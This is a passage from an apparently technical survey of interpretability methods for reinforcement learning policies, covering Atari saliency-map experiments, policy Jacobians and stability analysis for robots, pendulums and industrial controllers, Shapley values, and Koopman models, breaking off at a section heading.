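### Altering the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The agent might have learned that a rising score means reward, or it might be using the score as a kind of clock to determine its next move. Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the score to guide its path. They changed the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 samples of each for 1,000 time steps.

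All four changes lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, usually because it died earlier. The saliency of the score, however, stayed close to its original pattern. At each time step, the researchers compared the reward and the saliency with those of the original episode, and calculated the correlation between the two differences:

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur maps |
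|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

For gradient maps, the random, fixed and falling scores gave correlations of 0.281, 0.286 and 0.261. The paper's main text calls the object-map correlations insignificant for all but one change, but its detailed results show that three of the four are statistically significant. Even the largest of these, 0.274, is weak and accounts for only 7.5% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled early deaths, since they froze the reward and set the saliency to zero after the agent died.

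The drop in reward confirms that the score affects how the agent plays, so the saliency maps correctly highlighted it. But the experiment also shows that we can't infer from saliency how the agent uses the score, or how much changing it will hurt performance.

Agents that behave differently can have similar maps, partly because the blur formula squares the change in each action's output and adds up the results. Suppose the score adds 2 to the output for "left" in one network and 2 to the output for "right" in another, and blurring removes this contribution. The score's saliency is ½ × 2² = 2 in both maps, although it pushes the agents in opposite directions. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) addresses part of this problem with a network that produces a separate map for each action, so a reader can compare what supports "left" with what supports "right".

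### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Enemies close to the player also seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and calculated the correlation between each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and recalculated the correlations. If the hypothesis were right, the correlations would be clearly negative.

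| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemies moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemies moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.0298. The paper gives a p-value of 0.35, which fits the smaller number but is impossible for the larger one with 1,000 frames.)

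Object maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its salience, even in ordinary play, so the impression that close enemies are more salient was mostly mistaken. In blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close in ordinary play. When the researchers moved the enemies, this relationship disappeared for four of them and weakened for enemy 1. Something else that varies with distance, such as the part of the maze where encounters happen, may have caused the original correlation. For gradient maps, moving the enemies had no effect.

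These maps therefore cannot be used as evidence that the agent tracks how close its enemies are. The agent may still avoid enemies, since the researchers did not measure avoidance. A linear correlation over all distances could also miss an effect that occurs only when an enemy is about to catch the player.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool for suggesting hypotheses that experiments can test. For example, Greydanus and colleagues saw that the maps of several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents marked the corridors but not the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. Anyone can confirm the missing penalty without relying on the map.

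Even a saliency map used only for exploration has to be better than a guess, and one way to check it is to compare it with where people look. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a study in which agents' maps became more like human gaze during training. But if a network plays differently from a human, an accurate map of it should not look like human gaze, so agreement with gaze cannot show that a method is accurate.

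### Sanity checks and benchmarks

A sanity check tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The experimenter replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redraws the map. If the map hardly changes, it mainly reflects the image.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this check on five methods, using DQN agents for four games and 1,000 frames per game. Most methods passed, but the blur maps depended little on the output layer, which influences the action most directly. Painting the patches black instead of blurring them barely helped. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's output, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, largely solved the problem.

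They then tested whether the marked pixels matter to the agent:

1. Cover the whole frame with black or with random noise.
2. Uncover 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with the most salient.
3. After each step, record the Q-value or the advantage of the action the agent chose in the original frame.
4. Plot the results and measure the area under the curve. If the map is good, the output recovers quickly and the area is large.

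The table shows average results for Ms. Pac-Man. "Occlusion" covers patches with a solid colour, and SARFA is designed to pick out effects specific to the chosen action.

| Output measured | Frame covered with | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | Black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage | Black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Q-value | Noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
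| Advantage | Noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

With black, occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA was best for the advantage. With noise, a random map beat all three methods on the Q-value, and only blur beat the random map on the advantage. The results also varied a lot between frames, and no method was best in every game and setting.

This is partly because occlusion and SARFA had also used black patches to draw their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey and SARFA to noise, both did much better in the noise test, but their scores in the black test fell to about the level of random maps. A map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage to the image. The benchmark also has the problem that Atrey and colleagues identified, because the game could not produce a mostly black or noisy screen.

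A test on a system whose workings are completely known would avoid some of these difficulties. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in software that can calculate derivatives. It reproduces the memory and screen of the standard emulator exactly in all 64 games they tested. In Space Invaders, the ordinary derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number of pixels and a tiny change to the input does not move it. A gradient map would have wrongly shown that the joystick has no effect. When they replaced the position with a smooth approximation, the whole gradient fell on the cannon. So far they have studied only the console, without ranking saliency methods or explaining a trained agent.

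### Following saliency through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to Atrey's criticism by measuring the maps instead of interpreting a few of them by eye. They add up the saliency of all pixels that belong to each object, average over 50 frames and call the result the agent's attention to that object. They use the same frames throughout training, so any change in attention must come from the network. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the network's output among the neurons that contributed to it, layer by layer, back to the pixels.

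They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents soon paid less attention to the bricks and the on-screen score and more to the ball and paddle, before they were scoring noticeably better. Later, DQN and its variant QR-DQN shifted their attention back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of it, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored around 400, so the scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

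The maps suggested that DQN and QR-DQN would be more vulnerable to a change in the bricks. The researchers tested this by changing the bricks' colour and measuring

Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before.

Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, a loss of nearly all reward, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four. The differences in attention also appeared with gradient and blur maps.

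This test is stronger evidence than a map alone, because the maps indicated which agents would fail and which change would make them fail. Unlike a blurred patch, the recoloured bricks also kept their shape and position. The test shows that DQN depends on the bricks' colour, but not what it uses the bricks for. A2C and PPO were unaffected even though about a fifth of their attention was on the bricks, so attention is not proportional to dependence.

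In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues added another ball to Pong. In one version the extra ball was worth nothing, and in the other the agent earned a reward for hitting it. They gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents for which the extra ball was worthless still gave it some attention and sometimes played it. The experiment shows only a correlation between attention and behaviour, because the rewards could have shaped both.

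To use the method, someone must also decide in advance which pixels belong to which object, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss relationships such as distance and speed. In Amidar, for example, it could measure how much of an agent's attention is on the enemies, but not whether the agent responds to how close they are.

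## Sensor sensitivities of a walking robot and the linearised pendulum

Many controllers receive measured quantities such as angles, speeds and pressures instead of pixels. For these controllers, a derivative of the policy's output can measure, for example, how much extra torque the policy applies for each extra degree of tilt. Together with the equations of motion, such derivatives can also show whether a machine settles again after a small push.

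### Reading the policy Jacobian

For a policy with several inputs and actions, the derivatives form a matrix called the policy Jacobian, ∂π/∂s. Its entry in row i and column j,

Jᵢⱼ = ∂πᵢ/∂sⱼ,

is the rate at which action i changes with state variable j. Close to a state s₀, the policy is then approximately linear:

π(s) ≈ π(s₀) + J (s − s₀).

Control engineers call the entries of the Jacobian feedback gains. The one-dimensional machine with the policy −0.21 s has a gain of −0.21 everywhere, and the minus sign means the action opposes the deviation. A neural network's gains change from state to state, so each Jacobian explains the policy only near one state. Software that trains networks can calculate the Jacobian exactly. Without access to the weights, an investigator can estimate it by slightly changing one input at a time.

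The size of a gain depends on its units. One pendulum controller has gains of −20.5 per radian of angle and −3.1 per radian per second of speed. Measuring the angle in degrees, with the speed unchanged, reduces its gain to −0.36, which is smaller in size than the speed gain. Multiplying each gain by how much its variable typically varies gives a fairer comparison. If the angle varies by about 0.05 radians and the speed by about 0.3 radians per second, the two contribute almost equally, at 1.0 and 0.9 units of torque.

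Many training programs also rescale the inputs. If a program divides the speed by 8 before passing it to the network, the gain on the rescaled input is 8 times the physical gain.

### Nine kinds of feedback on a four-legged robot

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023), Yu, Yang and colleagues used derivatives to find which sensors a walking robot needs. They trained policies for a simulated Unitree A1, the four-legged robot also used in the formula experiments. The policies set target angles for its 12 joints 25 times per second. They took 64 numbers as input, of nine kinds: joint positions, joint velocities, joint torques, foot positions, foot contacts, the body's position, linear velocity and angular velocity, and a gravity vector that shows which way is down relative to the body.

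The researchers measured importance with integrated gradients. This method averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline state to the actual state and multiplies it by the distance travelled. With a baseline of zero and 25 points on the line, the score of input i is

Gᵢ = Σⱼ | sᵢ × (1/25) Σₖ ∂πⱼ/∂sᵢ |, where each derivative is taken at the state (k/25) s and k runs from 1 to 25.

Averaging the gradient along a line helps when an output has levelled off. In the example of the white ball on a black screen, the ordinary gradient at the ball was zero, but integrated gradients starting from a black screen would give each of the two ball pixels a score of 2 and the background pixel a score of 0. Multiplying by sᵢ also puts all the scores in units of the action, so the scores of inputs measured in radians and in metres per second can be compared.

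Yu and colleagues set below-average scores to zero, added up the rest over the whole movement and averaged these sums within each kind of feedback. They did this for 12 recordings each of trotting, bounding and getting up after a fall. Four kinds of feedback accounted for about 80% of the total importance: joint positions, the gravity vector, linear velocity and angular velocity. The same four ranked highest when the robot trained on rough ground or with faster or slower gaits.

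Importance also changed during a movement. The gravity vector mattered most while the robot was rolling over after a fall, followed by joint positions as it stood up. In each trotting and bounding cycle, the most important input alternated between joint positions and linear velocity.

### Retraining with fewer sensors

To test the ranking, the researchers trained new policies that received only the most important feedback for each task. They compared these with the full policies on five measures, such as forward speed, body height and joint torque, and averaged the ratios. They also threw a 10 kg box at the robot at 11 metres per second and made it cross rubble, which it had not encountered in training.

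| Task | Feedback kept | Number of inputs | Flat ground | Hit by box | Rubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint positions, gravity vector | 64 → 15 | 94.7% | 101.1% | 96.8% |
| Trotting | The same, plus linear velocity | 66 → 20 | 99.1% | 100.6% | 101.3% |
| Bounding | The same, plus linear and angular velocity | 66 → 23 | 93.7% | 97.4% | 96.1% |

(The percentages are relative to the full policy. The inputs for trotting and bounding include two clock signals.)

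The reduced policies also coped with sensor noise and with 10% changes in the robot's mass and in the strength of its joint control. With the bounding inputs, the robot also learned to pace and gallop. All these tests were in simulation.

Policies that received only the five less important kinds of feedback reached just 11.7% of the full policy's forward speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. For getting up, however, one such policy did about as well as the others, although training succeeded much less often. The less important feedback therefore provided enough information for that task.

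This is good evidence that a few kinds of feedback are enough to learn these skills. It is weaker evidence about which feedback the original policies used, because a retrained policy can learn to do without a sensor that the original depended on. A direct test would freeze or scramble one sensor reading while the original policy runs. The comparison also changed the starting poses. The full policies began their training episodes in random poses, while the reduced policies began in poses the researchers chose to suit each task, which may have made up for some of the missing information.

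The ranking also leaves out the most important input, the clock signals that track progress through each stride. They had 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any kind of feedback. Without them, the robot could not learn a regular gait. Yu and colleagues suggest the clock may also explain why foot contacts ranked low, since contacts follow the rhythm of the stride. Foot contacts might matter more on soft ground or for a policy that has to generate its own rhythm.

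The zero baseline also causes problems. The gravity vector always has length 1, so a vector of zeros isn't a possible orientation, and part of each line runs through states that can't occur. Any input whose current value is zero gets a score of zero, however strongly the policy would react to a change in it. For example, when the robot is walking perfectly level, its sideways tilt reading gets a score of zero, even if the policy uses that reading to keep the robot level.

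### Pressure and demand in a compressed-air system

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied sensitivities to an industrial controller. Factories use compressed air to drive tools, and producing it at a higher pressure than necessary wastes electricity. The researchers modelled a toolmaking plant with three compressors, two variable-speed and one on/off, and trained a PPO policy in simulation. The policy's inputs were the air pressure, a forecast of demand over the next 5 to 25 seconds and the current level of each compressor.

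In a simulation using recorded demand from one representative day, the policy used about 4% less energy than the plant's existing controller and kept the pressure below the 8 bar limit. One day is not enough to estimate the long-term saving, and the study focuses on explaining the policy.

For each input, Bezold and colleagues averaged the absolute value of the derivative over N = 800 random states:

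Gⱼ = (1/N) Σ |∂π(s)/∂sⱼ|.

Pressure ranked first in every version of the system, and the first value of the forecast usually came second. This makes physical sense, because pressure shows whether supply is currently keeping up with demand. However, the ranking could differ in normal operation, because it was computed at random states rather than the states the plant visits.

They also fixed the pressure and gradually raised the forecast demand. The policy's output rose smoothly with one compressor but jumped at certain points with three. The researchers interpret these jumps as the policy starting another compressor. An average derivative can miss such a jump because the output may be almost flat on both sides of it. The demand at which another compressor starts is probably more useful to an operator than an average sensitivity.

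### From the policy to the closed loop

The gain of −0.21 stabilised the one-dimensional machine when deviations grew by 20% per step, but not when they grew by 30%, so a test for stability has to include the environment.

Let s* be an equilibrium, a state in which the closed loop stays put: s* = f(s*, π(s*)). A small deviation δ changes the next state in two ways. It acts directly through the environment, by (∂f/∂s) δ. It also changes the action by (∂π/∂s) δ, which in turn changes the next state by (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s) δ. The next deviation is therefore approximately

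δ′ = A δ, where A = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s).

The matrix A is the closed-loop Jacobian. For the machine, it is the single number 1.2 + 1 × (−0.21) = 0.99, or 1.09 in the harder case.

With several variables, the test uses the eigenvalues of A. An eigenvalue λ is a number by which A multiplies every deviation in some direction, so n steps multiply such a deviation by λⁿ. If every eigenvalue has a size below 1, all small deviations shrink towards zero and the equilibrium is locally stable. If any has a size above 1, some deviations grow. If the largest size is exactly 1, the linear approximation doesn't determine whether the equilibrium is stable. Complex eigenvalues describe deviations that oscillate as they grow or shrink. In continuous time, the equilibrium is locally stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

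The equilibrium may not be where the designer wanted it, so Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, search numerically for the actual equilibrium before they calculate the Jacobian. They trained networks to imitate optimal controls for a simulated unstable system with 64 state variables. This is not reinforcement learning, but the test is the same. Ordinary networks had to become very accurate before they made the system even locally stable, and some very accurate ones still failed to settle it from more distant starting points.

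In the follow-up, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022), the same researchers use the policy Jacobian to design controllers. They subtract the network's gains at the goal and add those of a standard linear controller that is known to be stable there. The combined controller is locally stable even if the network is badly trained, and the network still shapes the actions farther from the goal. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee local stability, because a network's actions can be nearly correct at every test point and still have the wrong slope at the goal.

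### The pendulum near upright

The pendulum formula of Landajuela and colleagues is short enough to test by hand:

a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12 ω) / cos θ + 0.27.

As before, the angular acceleration is 15 sin θ + 3a, the torque a stays between −2 and 2, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds. These values follow the simulator's defaults. Cyranka and colleagues list those defaults as a gravity of 10, a length and mass of 1, and speeds between −8 and 8.

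**Equilibrium.** At rest, gravity and the motor must balance, so 15 sin θ + 3a = 0. Because of the constant 0.27, this happens at θ ≈ 0.017 radians, about one degree from upright.

Near this point, sin θ ≈ θ and cos θ ≈ 1, so the gain on the angle is −7.08 − 13.39 = −20.47 and the gain on the speed is −3.12.

**Closed loop.** If θ now stands for the deviation from the resting angle, the acceleration is

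15θ + 3 × (−20.47θ − 3.12ω) = −46.41θ − 9.36ω.

Without the motor, the coefficient of θ would be +15 and the pendulum would fall. The motor pulls the pendulum strongly back towards upright and adds damping.

**Eigenvalues.** In one step, the speed becomes

ω′ = ω + 0.05 × (−46.41θ − 9.36ω) = −2.32θ + 0.532ω.

The two simulation methods then give these new angles:

- explicit Euler: θ′ = θ + 0.05ω
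- semi-implicit Euler: θ′ = θ + 0.05ω′ = 0.884θ + 0.0266ω

Each pair of equations gives a two-by-two matrix with complex eigenvalues, whose magnitude is the square root of the matrix's determinant. This is √0.532 = 0.729 for semi-implicit Euler and √0.648 = 0.805 for explicit Euler. Both are below 1, so the upright position is locally stable with either method. After ten steps, or half a second, a small deviation shrinks to roughly 4% of its original size with semi-implicit Euler and 11% with explicit Euler.

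Yet Cyranka and colleagues proved that, under explicit Euler with the same time step, the pendulum can also rotate forever. One full turn takes 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds. The eigenvalues describe only small deviations, so the two results are consistent.

### How far the linear description reaches

The torque limit restricts the formula to small angles and angular velocities. When the pendulum is at rest, the formula gives a torque beyond the motor's limit once θ is below about −0.08 or above about 0.11 radians (−5 and 6 degrees). When the pendulum is exactly upright but moving, this happens at angular velocities below −0.55 or above 0.73 radians per second.

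The endless rotation lies far outside this region. The penalty θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001a² is at least 0.64 at every step of the rotation. Near the top, the angle and the torque contribute almost nothing, so the speed there must be at least about 2.5 radians per second. In continuous motion, even full braking can't stop a pendulum that passes upright faster than about 1.56 radians per second. The pendulum gets past the angle at which gravity's torque exceeds the motor's maximum and falls down the other side.

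The pendulum can still recover after leaving the linear region. If it is at rest at 0.3 radians, the motor is at its limit, but the motor's contribution of −6 outweighs gravity's 4.4. The motor can push the pendulum back from rest at any angle up to 0.41 radians.

The eigenvalues are also a poor guide to which simulator will cause trouble. The two formulas that Cyranka and colleagues retuned have these values near upright:

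| Retuned with | Gain on angle | Gain on speed | Largest eigenvalue, semi-implicit | Largest eigenvalue, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | −8.75 | −2.51 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CMA-ES | −8.16 | −2.09 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

By this test, both formulas are slightly more stable under explicit Euler, but their average losses there were about three and four times as large. With the formula retuned with gradients, the pendulum can even rotate endlessly in the training simulator, although the upright position is locally stable there too.

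Near upright, the two formulas respond to a small tilt in nearly the same way, as their total gains on the angle differ by only 7%. Their last terms, −0.70 sin θ and +0.24 sin θ, have opposite signs and seemed to describe different strategies, but the other terms almost make up for this difference near upright.

### Flat, broken and cancelling derivatives

Once the motor is at its limit, a slightly larger angle no longer changes the torque, so the derivative of the applied torque is zero. Someone reading only the derivative might conclude that the controller ignores the angle, when it is reacting as strongly as it can. How to interpret the Jacobian therefore depends on whether it describes the network's raw output or the action after the limit.

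Decision trees with constant leaves have the same problem everywhere, because their derivative is zero inside each leaf and undefined at the splits. Their output therefore changes only where the Jacobian doesn't exist. If a policy chooses between discrete actions such as "left" and "right", the investigator can instead differentiate the action probabilities or the difference between two Q-values. This shows how close the policy is to switching, but the closed-loop dynamics still change abruptly when it switches.

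Averaging sensitivities can hide a policy's strategy. In the pendulum formula retuned with gradients, the speed gain is −2.51 cos θ. It is −2.51 at the top, where the motor brakes, and +2.51 at the bottom, where the motor makes the swing higher. The average over all angles is zero, which wrongly suggests that speed doesn't matter. The average absolute value is 1.60, which shows that speed matters but not that the motor brakes in the upper half of the circle and adds to the swing in the lower half. Yu and colleagues and Bezold and colleagues both average absolute values, so their rankings can't show such changes of sign.

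Redundant sensors are harder to deal with. The robot's joint angles and body tilt together determine where its feet are. A derivative with respect to a knee angle holds the foot readings fixed, but on a working robot the knee can't move without changing them. The policy could get the same information from either source, and the way the gains are divided between them in training is more or less arbitrary. A low score for foot positions therefore doesn't mean that they are unimportant for walking.

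### Shapley values of a policy

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change from the current state, while a Shapley value compares knowing a feature with not knowing it. For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ], summed over all sets C of other features.

Here v(C) is the policy's expected output when only the features in C are known, and |C| is the number of those features. The weights average over every order in which the features can be revealed. Shapley values are the only scores that meet a set of fairness conditions. These include that the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known, and that two features that always have the same effect get the same score.

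Unlike a derivative, a Shapley value can be nonzero when the pendulum's torque is saturated. In the reference state, upright and at rest, the formula's torque is 0.27. At 0.3 radians and at rest, the applied torque is saturated at −2, so its derivative with respect to the angle is zero. The angle's Shapley value is −2 − 0.27 = −2.27, because only the angle differs from the reference.

In the linear region, if the missing features are replaced independently of the known ones, each Shapley value is the gain times the feature's distance from its average. With averages of zero, an angle of 0.05 and a speed of −0.3 have Shapley values of −1.02 and +0.94. These nearly cancel because the pendulum is leaning but already on its way back, which the gains alone would not show.

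Bezold and colleagues calculated both measures for the compressed-air controller, using 1,024 random states to fill in missing features. The rankings mostly agreed, but in the version with three compressors and three forecast values, the Shapley values put the level of one compressor above the first forecast value, while the derivatives put the forecast first. The Shapley values described the sum of all compressor settings, so an input that shifts work from one compressor to another could strongly affect both and still get a score near zero.

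They also examined a policy after only five rounds of training. The compressor level ranked highest and pressure mattered less. The researchers take this as evidence that such scores are meaningful only for a well-trained agent. But the scores may have been accurate, since a bad policy may respond to the wrong input, and a developer would want to know that. Researchers who trust explanations only when they look physically sensible can't use them to find such faults.

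Exact Shapley values also take far more computation. The robot's 64 inputs form about 18 billion billion sets of features, so in practice researchers have to estimate the values from samples. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem.

### Filling in the missing features

A network can't run with an input missing, so computing v(C) requires a rule for replacing the unknown features. The two common rules can give different explanations of the same policy.

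Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, s₁ = s₂, with an average of zero. The policy is a = −s₁, so the action does not depend directly on the second sensor. When both sensors read 1, the action is −1.

- The marginal rule draws the missing reading from all recorded values, whatever the other sensor shows. Learning s₂ then never changes the expected action, so the first sensor gets −1 and the second gets 0.
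- The conditional rule draws only from states that match the known readings. Learning s₂ = 1 reveals that s₁ is also 1, so either sensor alone is enough to predict the action. Each gets −0.5.

The marginal rule correctly shows which input the network uses, but it does so by running the network on states that never occur, in which the sensor readings contradict each other. The network's output for these states may be meaningless, as with the impossible screens in the Atari experiments. The conditional rule uses only realistic states, but it gives credit to a sensor that the policy does not use.

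*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* uses the conditional rule, based on the states the agent visits under its own policy. It criticises earlier studies for applying the software package SHAP without considering which rule to use, because SHAP offered only methods that treat features as independent. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor breaks needs the marginal rule, which correctly shows that nothing happens, while someone who wants to know which readings are enough to predict the controller's actions needs the conditional rule.

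### Shapley values of a value function

Some studies apply Shapley values to the critic instead of the policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* uses two small examples to show why the results give little information about how well the agent performs.

In the first, an agent moves through a two-by-two grid, and the best action is always "north". Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so moving north is worth 8 from the first row and 9 from the second. An observer who doesn't know the agent's position expects the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the first row lowers this to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. The row helps an observer predict the return, but the agent would go north and get the same return even if it couldn't see its row.

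The second example has the opposite problem. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player faces a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and every state has a value of 0. All the Shapley values are therefore 0. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a row and the player must block the third square. The player could lose without seeing those two marks, but their Shapley values are still 0.

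Both errors arise because the calculation hides features from the observer but assumes that the agent still sees them. To explain performance, Beechey and colleagues hide features from the agent itself and work out how its return changes. In the grid, this correctly gives both coordinates a value of zero. Their method must evaluate a different policy for each set of hidden features, whereas computing a Shapley value of the critic only requires running the same network on different inputs.

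## How a Koopman model turns nonlinear behaviour into a linear one

The closed-loop Jacobian gives a linear description of a policy and its environment, but only for small deviations from an equilibrium. A Koopman model can describe larger movements with a linear equation because it also tracks quantities calculated from the state, such as the square of a position. In the early 1930s, the mathematician Bernard Koopman showed that certain nonlinear systems from physics can be analysed this way, and engineers now fit such models to recorded data. For a trained policy, a few numbers from the model can show how quickly the behaviour settles and whether it oscillates.

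### A nonlinear system with an exact linear model

Let s′ = F(s) be the closed loop, with the policy already inside F. An observable g is any function of the state, such as a robot's height or the square of its speed. The Koopman operator K turns g into the function that gives its value one step later:

(Kg)(s) = g(F(s)).

K is linear even when F is not, because the next value of 2g + 3h is always twice the next value of g plus three times the next value of h. But K acts on infinitely many functions, so writing it as a matrix requires a finite list of observables in which each observable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values on the list.

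Some systems have such a list. Take

x′ = 0.9x, y′ = 0.5y + x².

The x² makes the system nonlinear, but x² itself follows a simple rule, since (0.9x)² = 0.81x². With w = x² as a third variable, the system becomes

- x′ = 0.9x
- y′ = 0.5y + w
- w′ = 0.81w

This model's matrix has rows (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0, 0.81). It is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues constructed a family of such systems in continuous time, in which any polynomial in x can replace x² (*Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, 2015).

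The model is exact for every starting point. From x = 1 and y = 0, for example, y rises to 1.31 in two steps and then decays. A linearisation at the origin drops the x² term and wrongly predicts that y stays at 0.

### What the eigenvalues, eigenfunctions and modes mean

An eigenfunction is an observable that K only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. Here x is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9, and x² is one with eigenvalue 0.81. To find the one for 0.5, try φ = y + cx². One step later it equals

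0.5y + x² + 0.81cx²,

which has to be 0.5(y + cx²). This requires 1 + 0.81c = 0.5c, so c = −1/0.31 and φ ≈ y − 3.23x².

The state is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions. The weights, called Koopman modes, show how much each eigenfunction contributes to each state variable.

| Eigenvalue | Eigenfunction | Mode for (x, y) | Steps to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | x | (1, 0) | 6.6 |
| 0.81 | x² | (0, 3.23) | 3.3 |
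| 0.5 | y − 3.23x² | (0, 1) | 1 |

After n steps, y is therefore

0.5ⁿ (y₀ − 3.23x₀²) + 0.81ⁿ × 3.23x₀².

The first term soon vanishes, so the system quickly approaches the parabola y = 3.23x² and then moves slowly along it to the origin. In a robot, a similar pattern could mean that the legs coordinate their steps within a moment, while the body takes much longer to reach its target speed.

A pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude 0.98 and angles of ±18 degrees describes an oscillation that repeats every 20 steps and loses about a third of its amplitude each cycle.

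Not every eigenvalue represents a separate process. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) shows that the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. The 0.81 above is 0.9², and including x³ would add 0.9³, or 0.729. The paper also notes that for a system with an equilibrium, all the eigenvalues depend only on the linearisation there. A Koopman model adds the eigenfunctions, which can apply far from the equilibrium.

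Eigenfunctions can also prove stability over a large region. In the worked system, V = |x| + |φ| is zero only at the origin and falls by at least 10% per step, because |x| shrinks by 10% and |φ| by half. V is therefore a Lyapunov function for the whole plane.

### Fitting a model to recordings

Usually nobody knows the equations of the closed loop, so the model has to come from data. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) takes pairs of consecutive states and finds the matrix A that minimises

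Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − A sₜ‖².

This is ordinary least squares. *Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2014) explains how to compress the states first when there are thousands of measurements, so that the matrix stays small.

Extended DMD (EDMD) does the same with a list of chosen observables instead of the raw state. With x, y and x² on the list, four consecutive noise-free states starting from (1, 0) are enough to recover the worked example's matrix exactly. For an unknown system, researchers often try polynomials, sines and cosines, or bump-shaped functions centred on different states.

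Past measurements can replace missing observables. Someone who records only y in the worked system can still predict it exactly, because

yₜ₊₂ = 1.31yₜ₊₁ − 0.405yₜ.

Here 1.31 is the sum of the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.81, and 0.405 is their product. The two latest values of y together contain the information that x² would have supplied. This is the idea behind time delays, which add earlier measurements to the list of observables.

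DMD with control, the method that Proctor and colleagues introduced, also uses the recorded actions. With z for the list of observables and u for the action, it fits

z′ = Az + Bu

by least squares, choosing A and B together. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, fits models of this form, with time delays, to the trajectories of trained agents.

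### A model of one policy or a model of the actions

A model z′ = Kz fitted to recordings of a policy describes the policy and the environment together, as do its eigenvalues, so it can't predict what would happen if the policy's actions were half as large. The model z′ = Az + Bu includes the action u separately. A is meant to describe what happens when the action is zero, and B what each action adds. An engineer can then test a different policy by substituting its actions for u.

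The eigenvalues of A can look very different from those of the closed loop. Tang (2025), in *Koopman-Nemytskii Operator of Nonlinear Controlled Systems and Its Learning for Controller Synthesis*, gives a one-variable example:

dx/dt = x − 2x² sgn(x) + a,

where sgn(x) is the sign of x and a lies between −1 and 1. With no action, the system moves away from 0 and settles at ½ or −½. A constant action of 1 takes it to 1, and a constant action of −1 takes it to −1. The policy a = −2x, limited to the allowed range, instead makes it settle at 0, which none of the constant actions does. Tang therefore proposes a model that takes the policy itself as an input, because similar policies tend to produce similar closed loops.

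The form z′ = Az + Bu also assumes that an action always has the same effect on the observables. In the worked system, this holds if the action is added to y. If it is added to x, the next value of x² is

(0.9x + u)² = 0.81x² + 1.8xu + u²,

and the effect of u now depends on x. Mezić and colleagues tested a simulated electric motor with a strongly nonlinear response to its input. The linear form had a median error of 0.276 over ten test runs, compared with 0.011 and 0.012 for two models that also used nonlinear functions of the input.

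### Poorly chosen observables

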